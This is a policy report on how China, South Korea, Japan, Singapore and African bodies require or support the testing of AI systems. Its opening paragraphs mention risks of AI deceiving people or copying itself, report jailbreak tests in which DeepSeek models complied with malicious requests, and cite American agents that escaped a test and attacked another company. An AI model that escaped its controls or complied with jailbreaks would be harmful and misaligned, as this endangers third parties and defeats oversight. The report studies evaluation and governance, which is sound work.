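TC260-003 told providers to watch for the risk that AI might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, or be used to make malware or biological or chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass marks for these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage. Some dangerous answers would still count as violations under broad headings such as national security. But testing whether a model gives forbidden answers in ordinary conversation does not measure how much help a determined attacker could get from it.

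DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, under which a model should refuse 95 percent of the questions in the refusal bank. In CAISI's jailbreak tests, even the most secure DeepSeek model complied with nearly all malicious requests. CAISI used different questions and conditions, so a model could do poorly in its tests and still meet the Chinese pass mark. The Chinese standard requires companies to monitor for jailbreak attacks but sets no pass mark for resisting them.

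The Interim Measures also do not require a developer to assess a system that it has not offered to the public, such as a powerful model kept for its own research. If a Chinese developer's unreleased agent escaped from a test and attacked another company, as American models did in July 2026, cybersecurity and criminal law might apply, but the Measures would not have required the developer to assess the agent beforehand.

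Chinese researchers are working on the missing tests. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable levels of risk. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Newer models have since overtaken those it tested, so the thresholds are more useful than the results. The thresholds have no legal force, and a company whose model crossed one would not lose its filing.

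Officials and companies have also begun to discuss such tests more openly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, calls for dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for developers to set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. Beijing-AISI helped lead the work, and contributors came from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax. The report does not represent the views of these organisations or the Chinese government.

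The government could turn these proposals into duties through a general AI law. In July 2026 its main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it would speed up work on one, according to Merits & Tree. The regulator could enforce such a law through the existing filing system, under which it already examines public services before release. To cover severe risks, legislators would have to add tests of what a model can do and extend the filing duty to models that are not offered to the public.

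## South Korea, Japan and Singapore: statute, government purchasing and voluntary testing

South Korea, Japan and Singapore host none of the leading AI developers, so they have less influence than the United States or China over how companies build the most advanced models. To get AI tested, South Korea uses a law with duties and fines, Japan sets conditions for the AI its ministries buy, and Singapore offers companies tools and testing partners.

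Suppose a company sells the same customer-service chatbot in all three countries. The chatbot runs on a large American model, accessed through an API. Before launch, it gets 15 of 500 test questions wrong, or 3 percent. The American developer then replaces the model, and the chatbot gets 35 of the same 500 questions wrong, or 7 percent.

### South Korea's duties for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, along with the enforcement decree that supplies its details. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers both.

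Article 32 covers the most powerful AI. According to BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a filing by a software industry association, it applies only to AI that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, uses the most advanced technology, and poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. The computing threshold matches California's and is ten times the EU's. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just over South Korea's threshold.

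Article 32 requires companies responsible for such AI to identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results to the minister. A developer would probably have to run tests to do this properly, but the article doesn't prescribe any particular test, pass mark or outside evaluator. This helps explain why Schwab and colleagues found no binding evaluation duty on model developers outside the EU.

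Because South Korea hosts no leading developer, Article 32 mainly concerns foreign companies for now. The Act requires large foreign providers to name a representative in South Korea whom the ministry can deal with.

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice with more detailed rules. Under the draft, a company would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would then have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days to describe the cause, the damage and its plans to prevent a repeat.

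The draft also covers companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and a Korean company fine-tunes it (trains it further on its own data) with another 3 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the ministry considered the change "substantial", a term the draft does not define, and the other two conditions held, the Korean company would take on all the duties of Article 32. BSA objects that such a company cannot see the original training data or test results. The objection is fair, and the ministry could address it by limiting the company's duties to the risks it added. BSA also wants the ministry to postpone the notice until a working group has finished reviewing the Act. BSA's members, which include OpenAI and Microsoft, would benefit from the delay.

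### High-impact AI

A second set of duties covers *high-impact AI*, meaning AI that can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), CSET's English translation, includes health care, nuclear facilities, transport, and decisions on jobs and loans among these areas. The hypothetical CV-screening program would probably be high-impact. The chatbot would not be if it only answered refund questions, but it might be if a bank used it to assess borrowers.

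The provider must have a user protection plan, arrange for human oversight and document its safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It must also "make efforts" to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. These duties might lead a careful company to test its product, but they set no minimum accuracy. The provider of a CV-screening program that wrongly rejected 20 percent of qualified applicants could comply if its paperwork and oversight were in order.

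Companies have to decide for themselves whether their product is high-impact, and many are unsure, though they can ask the ministry to confirm it. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). The same article reported confusion over the high-impact criteria. A lawyer at a November event said it was still unclear which company bears which duty (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

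### What Article 30 asks for

Article 30 deals directly with testing. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates its heading as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", whereas the headings of Articles 31 and 32 begin with "Obligation". The four paragraphs of Article 30 differ in force:

1. The minister *may* support verification and certification that organisations carry out on their own initiative, for example by funding research, equipment and training.
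2. The minister *may* give small companies information and financial help to get certified.
3. A company that develops or provides high-impact AI *must endeavour* to obtain verification or certification beforehand.
4. A public body that wants to use high-impact AI *must give priority consideration* to products that have it.

The third paragraph of Article 30 urges testing but does not require it. A company that asked for a quotation, found certification too expensive and recorded its reasons could argue that it had met its duty to endeavour. This wording also makes the provision hard to classify for researchers who sort legal texts by how binding they are. The fourth paragraph, which has the firmest wording, requires public buyers to consider certified products first but lets them choose others. The ministry's December 2024 summary describes Article 30 as a basis for government support of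 private efforts.

### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: not telling users in advance that a product uses AI, not naming a representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A company cannot be fined for going without certification. One that neglects its duties under Article 32 faces a fine only if it also disobeys the ministry's order. Obeying the order could cost the company more than the fine, because it might have to change or suspend a profitable service.

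The ministry is not imposing fines for at least the first year, so they could begin in January 2027 at the earliest. It also said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, accuses the ministry of neutralising the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its scope. A grace period is reasonable while companies cannot tell which rules apply to them, but even after it ends, the fine will be small for a large developer.

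Members of South Korea's parliament introduced nine amendments to the AI Basic Act between June 22 and August 3 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. In November the presidential AI strategy council decided that the government should amend existing laws before writing new ones, so changes to testing duties would probably come through the AI Basic Act.

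### The Korean institute and certification

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within ETRI, a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications, with plans for about 30 staff. Its legal basis is Article 12 of the Act. It studies risks, develops evaluation methods and works with foreign institutes, but it cannot order a developer to hand over a model. It also helps Korean companies with foreign rules. For example, *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, by 최, 송 and colleagues, is a guide to the EU's code of practice.

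Another organisation, the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), handles certification. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, TTA and the ministry issued the country's first standard for trustworthy AI in December 2023, covering a system from planning to monitoring. TTA uses the standard for a voluntary certificate called CAT. Under Article 30, a certificate could help sell the CV program to public bodies. The Asia Business Daily reported in November 2025 that the government also planned to help pay for testing, certification and impact assessments.

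Public buyers may confuse this certificate with a new procurement check. Since July 2026, an AI industry association has checked whether products really use AI, with technical help from TTA. State bodies must consider confirmed products first when they buy, but may choose others. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the decree amendment that created the check. The check protects buyers from ordinary software labelled as AI, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so a chatbot that gets 7 percent of answers wrong can be confirmed just like one that gets 3 percent wrong.

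### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The Act set up an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan for AI. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures but face no penalty for refusing. The Act contains no high-risk category, computing threshold or duty to test.

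The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the company guidance or advice. In January 2026 it looked into the chatbot Grok after users made sexualised images of real people with it, and asked Grok's operator to improve the safeguards. Such a request can embarrass a company into acting, but if the company doesn't act, the government has to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy or defamation.

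Japan's AI Safety Institute has operated since February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. It has published guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming. The evaluation guide covers ten subjects, including toxic output, misinformation, privacy and robustness, and the institute has released software that helps companies test for them. The institute had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government announced plans to double that number quickly and eventually reach about 200. Even with more staff, it would still need a developer's agreement to examine a model before release.

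### How a Japanese guideline becomes a contract

The Japanese government has more leverage as a customer. The Digital Agency, which is responsible for government IT, issued its first guideline on buying and using generative AI in May 2025. Under the guideline, each ministry appoints a chief AI officer and classifies the risk of a planned system by who will use it, what work it will do, whether it handles confidential or personal data, and whether an official checks the output before anyone relies on it. A chatbot that answers citizens directly would therefore get more attention than one that drafts internal memos. An expert board advises on high-risk projects.

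Under the 2026 guideline, officials use check sheets to decide what to require from a supplier. They verify the system before release and again after a major update of the model. The second check is important for the imagined chatbot because its error rate more than doubled when the American developer changed the underlying model, even though the company had not changed its own software.

The ministry would also need enough test questions to detect the increase in the error rate. With 500 questions, and treating the two tests as separate samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1 to 7 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 questions and the same error rates, the interval would run from about −2 to +10 points, and the ministry could not tell whether the chatbot had become worse.

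The guideline does not legally bind the company, but the ministry can copy the items on a check sheet into its call for bids, and a supplier that can't meet them may lose the sale. Once the supplier signs, its answers can become contract terms. If the chatbot then fails verification, the ministry can refuse to accept it, demand a correction or end the contract, depending on what they agreed. The company may also find it cheaper to sell one well-tested version to all its customers than to maintain a separate one for the government. Private buyers can copy the check sheets too.

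This influence is limited to companies that want government business, and it is weaker when there are few suppliers. A ministry can negotiate with the chatbot company, but that company probably cannot make a large American developer keep an old model running or announce every change. The supplier fills in much of the paperwork, and the quality of the verification depends on officials who may never have tested AI. A missing question on the check sheet could go unnoticed in every ministry that uses it.

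### Singapore's tools and pilots

Singapore has no general AI law that requires testing. Its media and communications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), introduced AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit, in 2022. In 2023 IMDA made the software open source and set up a foundation to develop it further.

AI Verify covers eleven principles, including fairness, robustness and human oversight. Companies answer questions about their procedures and run technical tests on their own computers, so they do not have to hand over their data or model. The original tests were for conventional systems that sort or predict, such as the CV program. These tests can, for example, compare a system's error rates for men and women. AI Verify sets no ethical standard or pass mark, and a company that runs the tests receives a report, not an official approval. In 2024, IMDA added Project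 Moonshot, a separate toolkit for large language models.

In early 2025 IMDA and the foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI, including a hospital and a bank, with 16 specialist testers. The testers examined whole applications instead of the underlying models, because the same model can be reliable in one product and unreliable in another. For instance, a hospital that uses AI to summarise medical reports needs to know whether the summaries leave out findings, and a general benchmark would not show this.

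The pilot's findings, published in May 2025, are mostly about method:

- Testers first had to work out which failures mattered in the particular use.
- Suitable test data rarely existed, so they had to create realistic and difficult cases.
- Testing only the final answer could hide the cause of an error. In a chatbot that looks up documents before it replies, the search may have failed or the model may have misread the right document.
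- Human reviewers were too slow for large tests, so many testers used a language model as a judge, which needed careful checking.

The judge needs checking because its own mistakes distort the error rate it reports. Suppose a chatbot invents facts in 60 of 1,000 answers. A judge that catches 80 percent of these but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the good answers will flag 48 + 47 = 95, for an error rate of 9.5 percent instead of 6. Testers can correct the figure to (9.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 6 percent, but only if human reviewers have measured the judge's own errors on a sample.

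The pilot showed that private testers can examine many kinds of application within a few months, but it provides little evidence on how safe those applications are. This is because the participants volunteered and agreed the scope of the tests among themselves, and the published case studies concentrate on testing methods rather than comparable scores.

IMDA used this experience to develop its 2026 Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. The draft it released for comment in May 2025 covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. The kit helps a company choose tests for its product and interpret the results. It is voluntary, and the company decides what error rate it can accept.

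In July 2025 IMDA turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents. IMDA hoped the results would lead to testing standards and later to accreditation of testers. Taking part in the pilot did not certify a tester's competence, so until accreditation begins, a buyer has to judge a tester by its reputation and its report.

Singapore also has an AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, which does research and has led joint testing exercises with other countries. Like its Korean and Japanese counterparts, it cannot compel a company to submit a model.

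### The same chatbot in three countries

What the company has to do depends on the country and on the customer:

| Customer and use | South Korea | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop, questions about refunds | Tell users that it is AI; no test required | No test required | Voluntary test |
| Bank, assessment of loan applicants | Probably high-impact: user protection, human oversight and records; certification encouraged | No test required by the AI Promotion Act | Voluntary test, unless the bank or its regulator asks for more |
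| Ministry, questions about benefits | Tell users that it is AI; further duties if it influences decisions on benefits | Check sheets, and verification before release and after a major model update | Voluntary test, unless the ministry asks for more |

The lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a South Korean shop offering its customers a chatbot based on an outside model is an "AI business operator" under the Act. Both the shop and the chatbot company may therefore have duties. The rise in errors from 3 to 7 percent would not breach those duties, provided users know they are dealing with AI. If the bank used the chatbot, the chatbot company would have to manage the extra risk, and the ministry could order it to do so. Of the three countries, only South Korea has an AI law that could place binding safety duties on the American developer, if the developer's model meets the conditions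 of Article 32. Those duties concern severe risks, however, so the developer would not have to tell anyone that refund answers had become less accurate.

In Japan, the ministry would probably find the problem when it repeated its verification, and could insist on a correction before citizens saw more wrong answers. The shop and the bank might use the same faulty version for months. They would benefit from the ministry's test only if the company corrected the product for all its customers.

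In Singapore, a specialist tester could give the company the most useful diagnosis, such as finding that the new model ignores the shop's refund policy when a customer asks two questions at once. The company could fix the fault, or keep the report private and continue selling the chatbot. Data-protection law would apply if the chatbot disclosed personal information, but a wrong answer about a refund would normally be a matter between the shop and its customer. The company could also attach the Singapore report to its bid in Japan, where the ministry would have to decide for itself how far to trust the tester.

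## The African Union strategy, Kenya's institute and joint international testing

The African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 states, has a continental strategy that calls for AI safety standards but does not set any. Kenya's AI safety institute is the only African member of the international network of government AI testers. Its staff have written tasks and judged answers in two of the network's three published exercises, but the published records show other institutes running the models.

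### What the continental strategy creates

Ministers on the African Union's Executive Council adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. The eleventh of its fifteen action areas is to adopt technical standards that would make AI safer and more secure, but the chapter on safety names no standard and assigns nobody to write one. The chapter describes a safe system mainly as one that keeps intruders out and does not leak data. The actions it lists include an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence to analyse risks, stronger national cybersecurity and an annual conference.

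The strategy's governance chapter proposes that the AU help member states set up independent institutions to oversee AI, enforce standards "as they emerge" and offer redress. It also proposes public registers of AI systems and their incidents, standards for government purchasing, and a regional ethics board to review plans for large new AI systems. That board would come closest to a testing authority, but the strategy does not require developers to apply to it, and the companies that build the largest systems are outside Africa.

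None of this binds companies, and the strategy sets no penalty for a government that does nothing. Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out. The strategy also has no budget. The African Union plans to raise money from members, companies and donors, and to hold two forums on financing by 2030. In 2025, a later declaration announced a $60 billion African AI fund for infrastructure, talent and businesses, but not specifically for testing.

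The timetable is also slow, with 2025 and 2026 set aside for governance frameworks, national strategies and fundraising, and the core projects starting in 2028, after a review. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 percent of the states measured. They call for an African AI safety institute and for test sets in at least 25 African languages.

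The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has also taken a non-binding approach. Its voluntary 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics is written for companies and includes a risk-assessment template they can fill in themselves, whereas the AU strategy is addressed mostly to governments. In 2025 ASEAN's leaders agreed to set up an AI safety network, through which members can share expertise but cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Singapore, an ASEAN member, already has test software, specialist testers and an institute that leads international exercises, while no AU member has comparable facilities.

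### The Kenyan and Nigerian bills

Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Neither country has such a system yet, and Kenya's bill is close to failing.

Senator Karen Nyamu's bill had its first reading on April 2, 2026, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). It would create an AI Commissioner, whose office would "perform conformity audits and post-market surveillance", as quoted in The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*. The office would also approve private auditors, compete with them and enforce the law. This would let a small country staff one body instead of three, but no other body would check the office's own audits.

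Kenya's Senate bill would require providers of high-risk systems to assess risks and impacts and keep records of inputs and outputs for five years, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*. The bill leaves the details of what counts as high-risk to later regulations, according to the definition quoted in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, a commentary by the law firm Oraro. Companies therefore could not tell from the bill alone whether it covered them.

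The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that members found the penalties too harsh and the compliance rules too heavy for a young industry. Fines could reach 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or a percentage of turnover, and some offences carried up to two years in prison. The objection has some merit because many Kenyan AI companies are start-ups that adapt free models on thin margins, though the committee could have proposed lower fines or exempted small firms. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on December 4 that a Senate committee had recommended delaying AI legislation until there is a national policy. The Senate could still take the bill up.

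The Nigerian bill had apparently not become law by mid-2026. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) reviews the country's rules and discusses a central bank circular and a national strategy but no AI statute. The ethics commission and steering committee proposed in that strategy did not exist yet.

### A missing test in Nigerian finance

In a March 2026 circular, the Central Bank of Nigeria ordered banks, payment companies and other institutions to install automated systems that monitor transactions and detect fraud, before anyone had decided how to test this kind of AI. Banks have 18 months to comply and the others have 24. All of them must audit the systems every year, keep humans in charge and be able to explain alerts. But the circular does not require any test before an institution buys a system or switches it on, so a faulty one could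 block customers' accounts for months before its first audit.

Uduimoh and colleagues built a test set called SafeAlert to show what such a test could find. It contains 150 messages of the kind Nigerian bank customers receive, of which 66 are genuine, 58 fraudulent and 26 ambiguous. Six commercial language models sorted the messages, first without instructions, then with a general safety instruction, and finally with an instruction that named Nigerian banks and explained local fraud patterns.

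Without instructions, GPT-4o mini flagged 54 of the 66 genuine messages as suspicious or fraudulent. It flagged 26 with the general instruction and 32 with the Nigerian one, a difference that may well be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly flagged only four genuine messages under the Nigerian instruction, so a bank that compared only false alarms would have chosen it, even though it missed 15 of the 58 scams.

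The models also received 160 requests to write fraudulent material, such as a script for persuading a phone company to transfer a victim's number. Mistral Small complied with 99.4 percent of them without instructions and 3.1 percent with the general instruction. That instruction reduced its false alarms about honest banks much less, from 85 to 45 percent.

These results have little bearing on the systems the central bank ordered, because SafeAlert tests how general chat models read text messages, while anti-laundering software mostly looks for patterns in payments. The models tested are small or now old, and the researchers wrote the messages themselves, all in English, although Nigerian fraudsters also use Pidgin. The experiment does support the narrower point that a good score on the common safety benchmarks cannot show that a model recognises a Nigerian bank alert, since those benchmarks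 contain none.

Uduimoh and colleagues blame a lack of rules rather than resources, because their evaluation cost less than $2.50 in model fees. That figure leaves out most of the cost. A Nigerian fraud expert had to review the labels, reviewers corrected 24 of them, and a regulator would need staff to check the banks' reports. Still, these are modest demands for a central bank, which could add the test to its circular without new legislation. It would also have to choose a maximum error rate, since the proposal specifies what banks should report but sets no pass mark. The EU offers no model for this, because its AI Act excludes fraud detection from the high-risk category.

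### Three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began joint testing in November 2024 and changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. Adan and colleagues reviewed its three published exercises and recorded what each of ten member institutes did. They found no later exercise as of October 2026.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
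|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Harmful answers in ten languages; cybersecurity | AI agents: data leaks and fraud; cybersecurity |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Singapore; United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| Others that ran models | None recorded | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |
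| Kenya's recorded role | None | Judged and analysed answers in Kiswahili | Wrote ten tasks; translated, judged and analysed |

In the pilot, the leaders tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The American institute ran the 14-language benchmark, and the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

The February exercise tested safety rather than knowledge. Institutes translated prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, more than 6,000 in all. Singapore ran them on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, using its Moonshot platform. A language model scored the answers, and speakers of each language checked the scores. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. Some answers included a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions, and a hurried scorer could mistake these for refusals.

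In July the institutes tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and was one of only two institutes outside the leadership to add any. Singapore ran these tasks and supplied the scoring guides.

Automated scoring was a weak point. In February, the scoring model disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. In July, disagreement ranged from 15 to 41 percent, depending on the scoring model, and was generally worst for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If the only verdicts were "safe" and "unsafe", random guessing would produce about 50 percent disagreement. Agents are harder to score than single answers because the scorer has to follow a long series of actions. A government that wanted to act on a Kiswahili result could not yet rely on the automated score and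 would need human reviewers who speak the language.

### Who controls an evaluation

Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in such exercises does not make an institute an independent evaluator. In November 2026 they proposed a framework, PAAI, named after the four things it examines:

- *Power* has two parts. Design authority means deciding which harms to test, with which tasks and scoring rules. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and access to the model.
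- *Access* covers the terms on which others supply those resources, such as how long they last and whether the supplier can withdraw them.
- *Adequacy* is about quality: whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system.
- *Independence* is the evaluator's ability to choose a target, run the test, publish the results and repeat the work without needing anybody's approval.

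They applied PAAI to African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Their search found more than 200 sources. They examined 47 closely and kept twelve projects. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents and resolved disagreements by discussion. For the joint exercises, they made one record per institute per exercise, 29 in total (the United States skipped the third exercise).

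Six of the results show the range:

| Project | Who designed it | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's institute, February 2025 | Others | Others | None |
| Kenya's institute, July 2025 | Partly Kenya | Others | Minimal |
| Uhura, science and truthfulness questions in six African languages | African researchers | Others | Partial |
| Lelapa AI, a small African language model | African company | Partly the company | Partial |
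| Sunbird AI, speech recognition | African organisation | The organisation | High |
| SAfriSenti, sentiment in tweets | African universities | The universities | High |

Uhura's team chose its questions and published freely, but it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' ordinary online services. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors. Sunbird paid for about 20 hours of computing with a foundation grant. No project in the sample that designed its own test but didn't control the infrastructure was rated above "partial".

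The members that led joint exercises always ran the models too. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs. Canada is rich, so national income cannot fully explain this. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of an exercise and keep the right to reuse the tests.

### How much the coding can show

The main result follows largely from the definitions. A project counts as "partial" if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that somebody can withdraw. Any project that designs its own test and runs it on a company's free credits is therefore "partial", whatever happens in practice. Adan and colleagues concede that the link is partly built into the definitions. To show that dependence harms evaluation, they would need cases in which a team avoided a target, softened a finding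 or lost its access. The documents on Uhura and similar projects contain no such cases, although a team that censored itself would be unlikely to record it.

Some of the coding is also debatable. Under the stated rule, an evaluator that uses a technology company's credits has "partial" control of its infrastructure. Lelapa, which used Microsoft credits, is coded as partial, but Uhura and two other projects that relied on company credits are coded as having no control. This difference may be justified because Lelapa tested its own model. Recoding the other three would move them into a more favourable group but leave their independence at "partial".

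Neither of the two projects with high independence set out to test a powerful company's model. Sunbird trained the speech models it evaluated, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing models. The two projects show that African organisations can run sound evaluations on small budgets, but not that a grant would let anyone examine an unreleased model from OpenAI or Google. None of the twelve projects documents access to a model before release, and none of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents all the conditions in AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations.

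Seven of the 29 records are blank because the pilot report names only its three leaders. Another three records cover those leaders. The remaining 19 come from the two later reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

Adan and colleagues also point out that the July scoring worked worst in languages whose speakers had little or no say over the tools. In February, however, disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9 percent, ahead of Telugu at 15.0, even though Japan co-led that part of the exercise and ran its own tests. Scarce training data may explain the problems with Kiswahili and Telugu better than the division of work does, but it would not explain the Japanese result.

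Nor can documents show whether Kenya wanted to run the models. It may have preferred to spend its time on tasks that only it could write, and Canada may have made a similar choice. Interviews, which the researchers plan, could settle this. A more direct check would be to give the Kenyan institute the February test set and see whether it could repeat the exercise. Both models have published weights. The smaller one has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single high-end graphics card. The institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no dedicated computers on the public record, so one machine and permission to reuse the data might achieve more than another invitation to annotate. (Its status is itself a little unclear: Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute.)

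PAAI also does not measure the authority gap. For the July exercise, it places the EU AI Office below Singapore's institute because the Office ran tests that others had designed, even though only the Office is backed by the power to fine developers. If Kenya gained everything PAAI measures, it could produce its own evidence that a chatbot helps fraudsters in Kiswahili, but without a law like the stalled bill, it would still depend on the developer to fix the fault.

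### Systems already in use

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) raise the more basic objection that safety institutes are testing the wrong things. They argue that the institutes exist to study the most advanced models and have no mandate to check the systems that already allocate welfare, health care or farm credit in poorer countries. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found no full audit for sub-Saharan Africa.

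One of their own audits examined a statistical model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk. Its developers reported 0.94 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included none. A joint exercise on language models would not have found these faults, because the system was not a language model and the errors came from local records and choices.

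Dividing the work makes sense because an institute with a few dozen staff can't audit every welfare office. The institute tests models that thousands of products share, while health, finance and welfare regulators check particular uses. The joint exercises are also relevant to products in use, since a company building a Kiswahili chatbot would want to know that one model gives far more harmful answers than another. Galdon Clavell and Magaard answer that richer countries have other layers of scrutiny beneath their institutes, which much of the world lacks. This is a convincing reason to build those layers, but a weaker reason to change what the institutes do.

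They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. Eticas, the auditing organisation that published their paper, would gain work from such a rule, but the idea is practical because a funder can write the duty into a contract without waiting for parliament, much as Japanese ministries do with their suppliers. They say no major funder of AI in these regions sets this condition yet, though some have commissioned audits anyway. In Brazil, the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned and published an audit of a hospital system that predicts which patients will deteriorate. The auditors found that the system underestimated the risk for women aged 18 to 39.

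The contract would also have to require publication. An international funder also prompted the audit of the child-risk model. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but neither the funder nor the government has released it, and the auditors do not know whether anyone corrected the model.

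## Checking what legal texts require: the provision-by-provision method

A single law can oblige one company to test its AI, encourage another to do so and set up an institute with no power over either. Comparisons of whole laws tend to hide these differences. For instance, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) summarises South Korea's AI Basic Act in one table row, which covers transparency, the most powerful models and high-impact AI but leaves out Article 30, on certification. Researchers can find out what a government requires by going through its legal texts one provision at a time and recording the same facts about each.

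Schwab and colleagues used this method in their August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions and published enough of it for others to reuse. They contradict themselves about Article 30, which makes that article a good test of how much can depend on a single entry.

### Deciding which texts count

Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They did not accept summaries or news reports as sources. A text qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI. A text without a definition could qualify if it contained rules on risks specific to such models. Loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks.

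Texts other than national strategies also had to require a specific person or organisation to do something, which removed documents that only describe good practice. The researchers kept bills that had not passed, labelling them as non-binding. They excluded expired and withdrawn texts, court judgments, companies' voluntary commitments, and anything on defence or national security. That left 101 documents.

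These choices affect what the totals mean. The AI Act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems will bind the company behind the hypothetical CV-screening program, but the study leaves the assessment out of its list of binding tests, apparently because it applies to AI of any kind. A low count therefore means only that few binding rules on testing are specific to general-purpose AI. Governments may have other binding rules that apply to AI more broadly.

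The choice of texts can also bias the results. Twelve documents qualified only because they define generative AI by what it produces, and such documents mostly deal with using AI tools rather than building them. Schwab and colleagues repeated their main analysis without these twelve and found the same overall pattern.

### What to record about each provision

The study's basic unit is one section of a document, such as an article of a law. The researcher copies the exact wording and then fills in a fixed set of fields.

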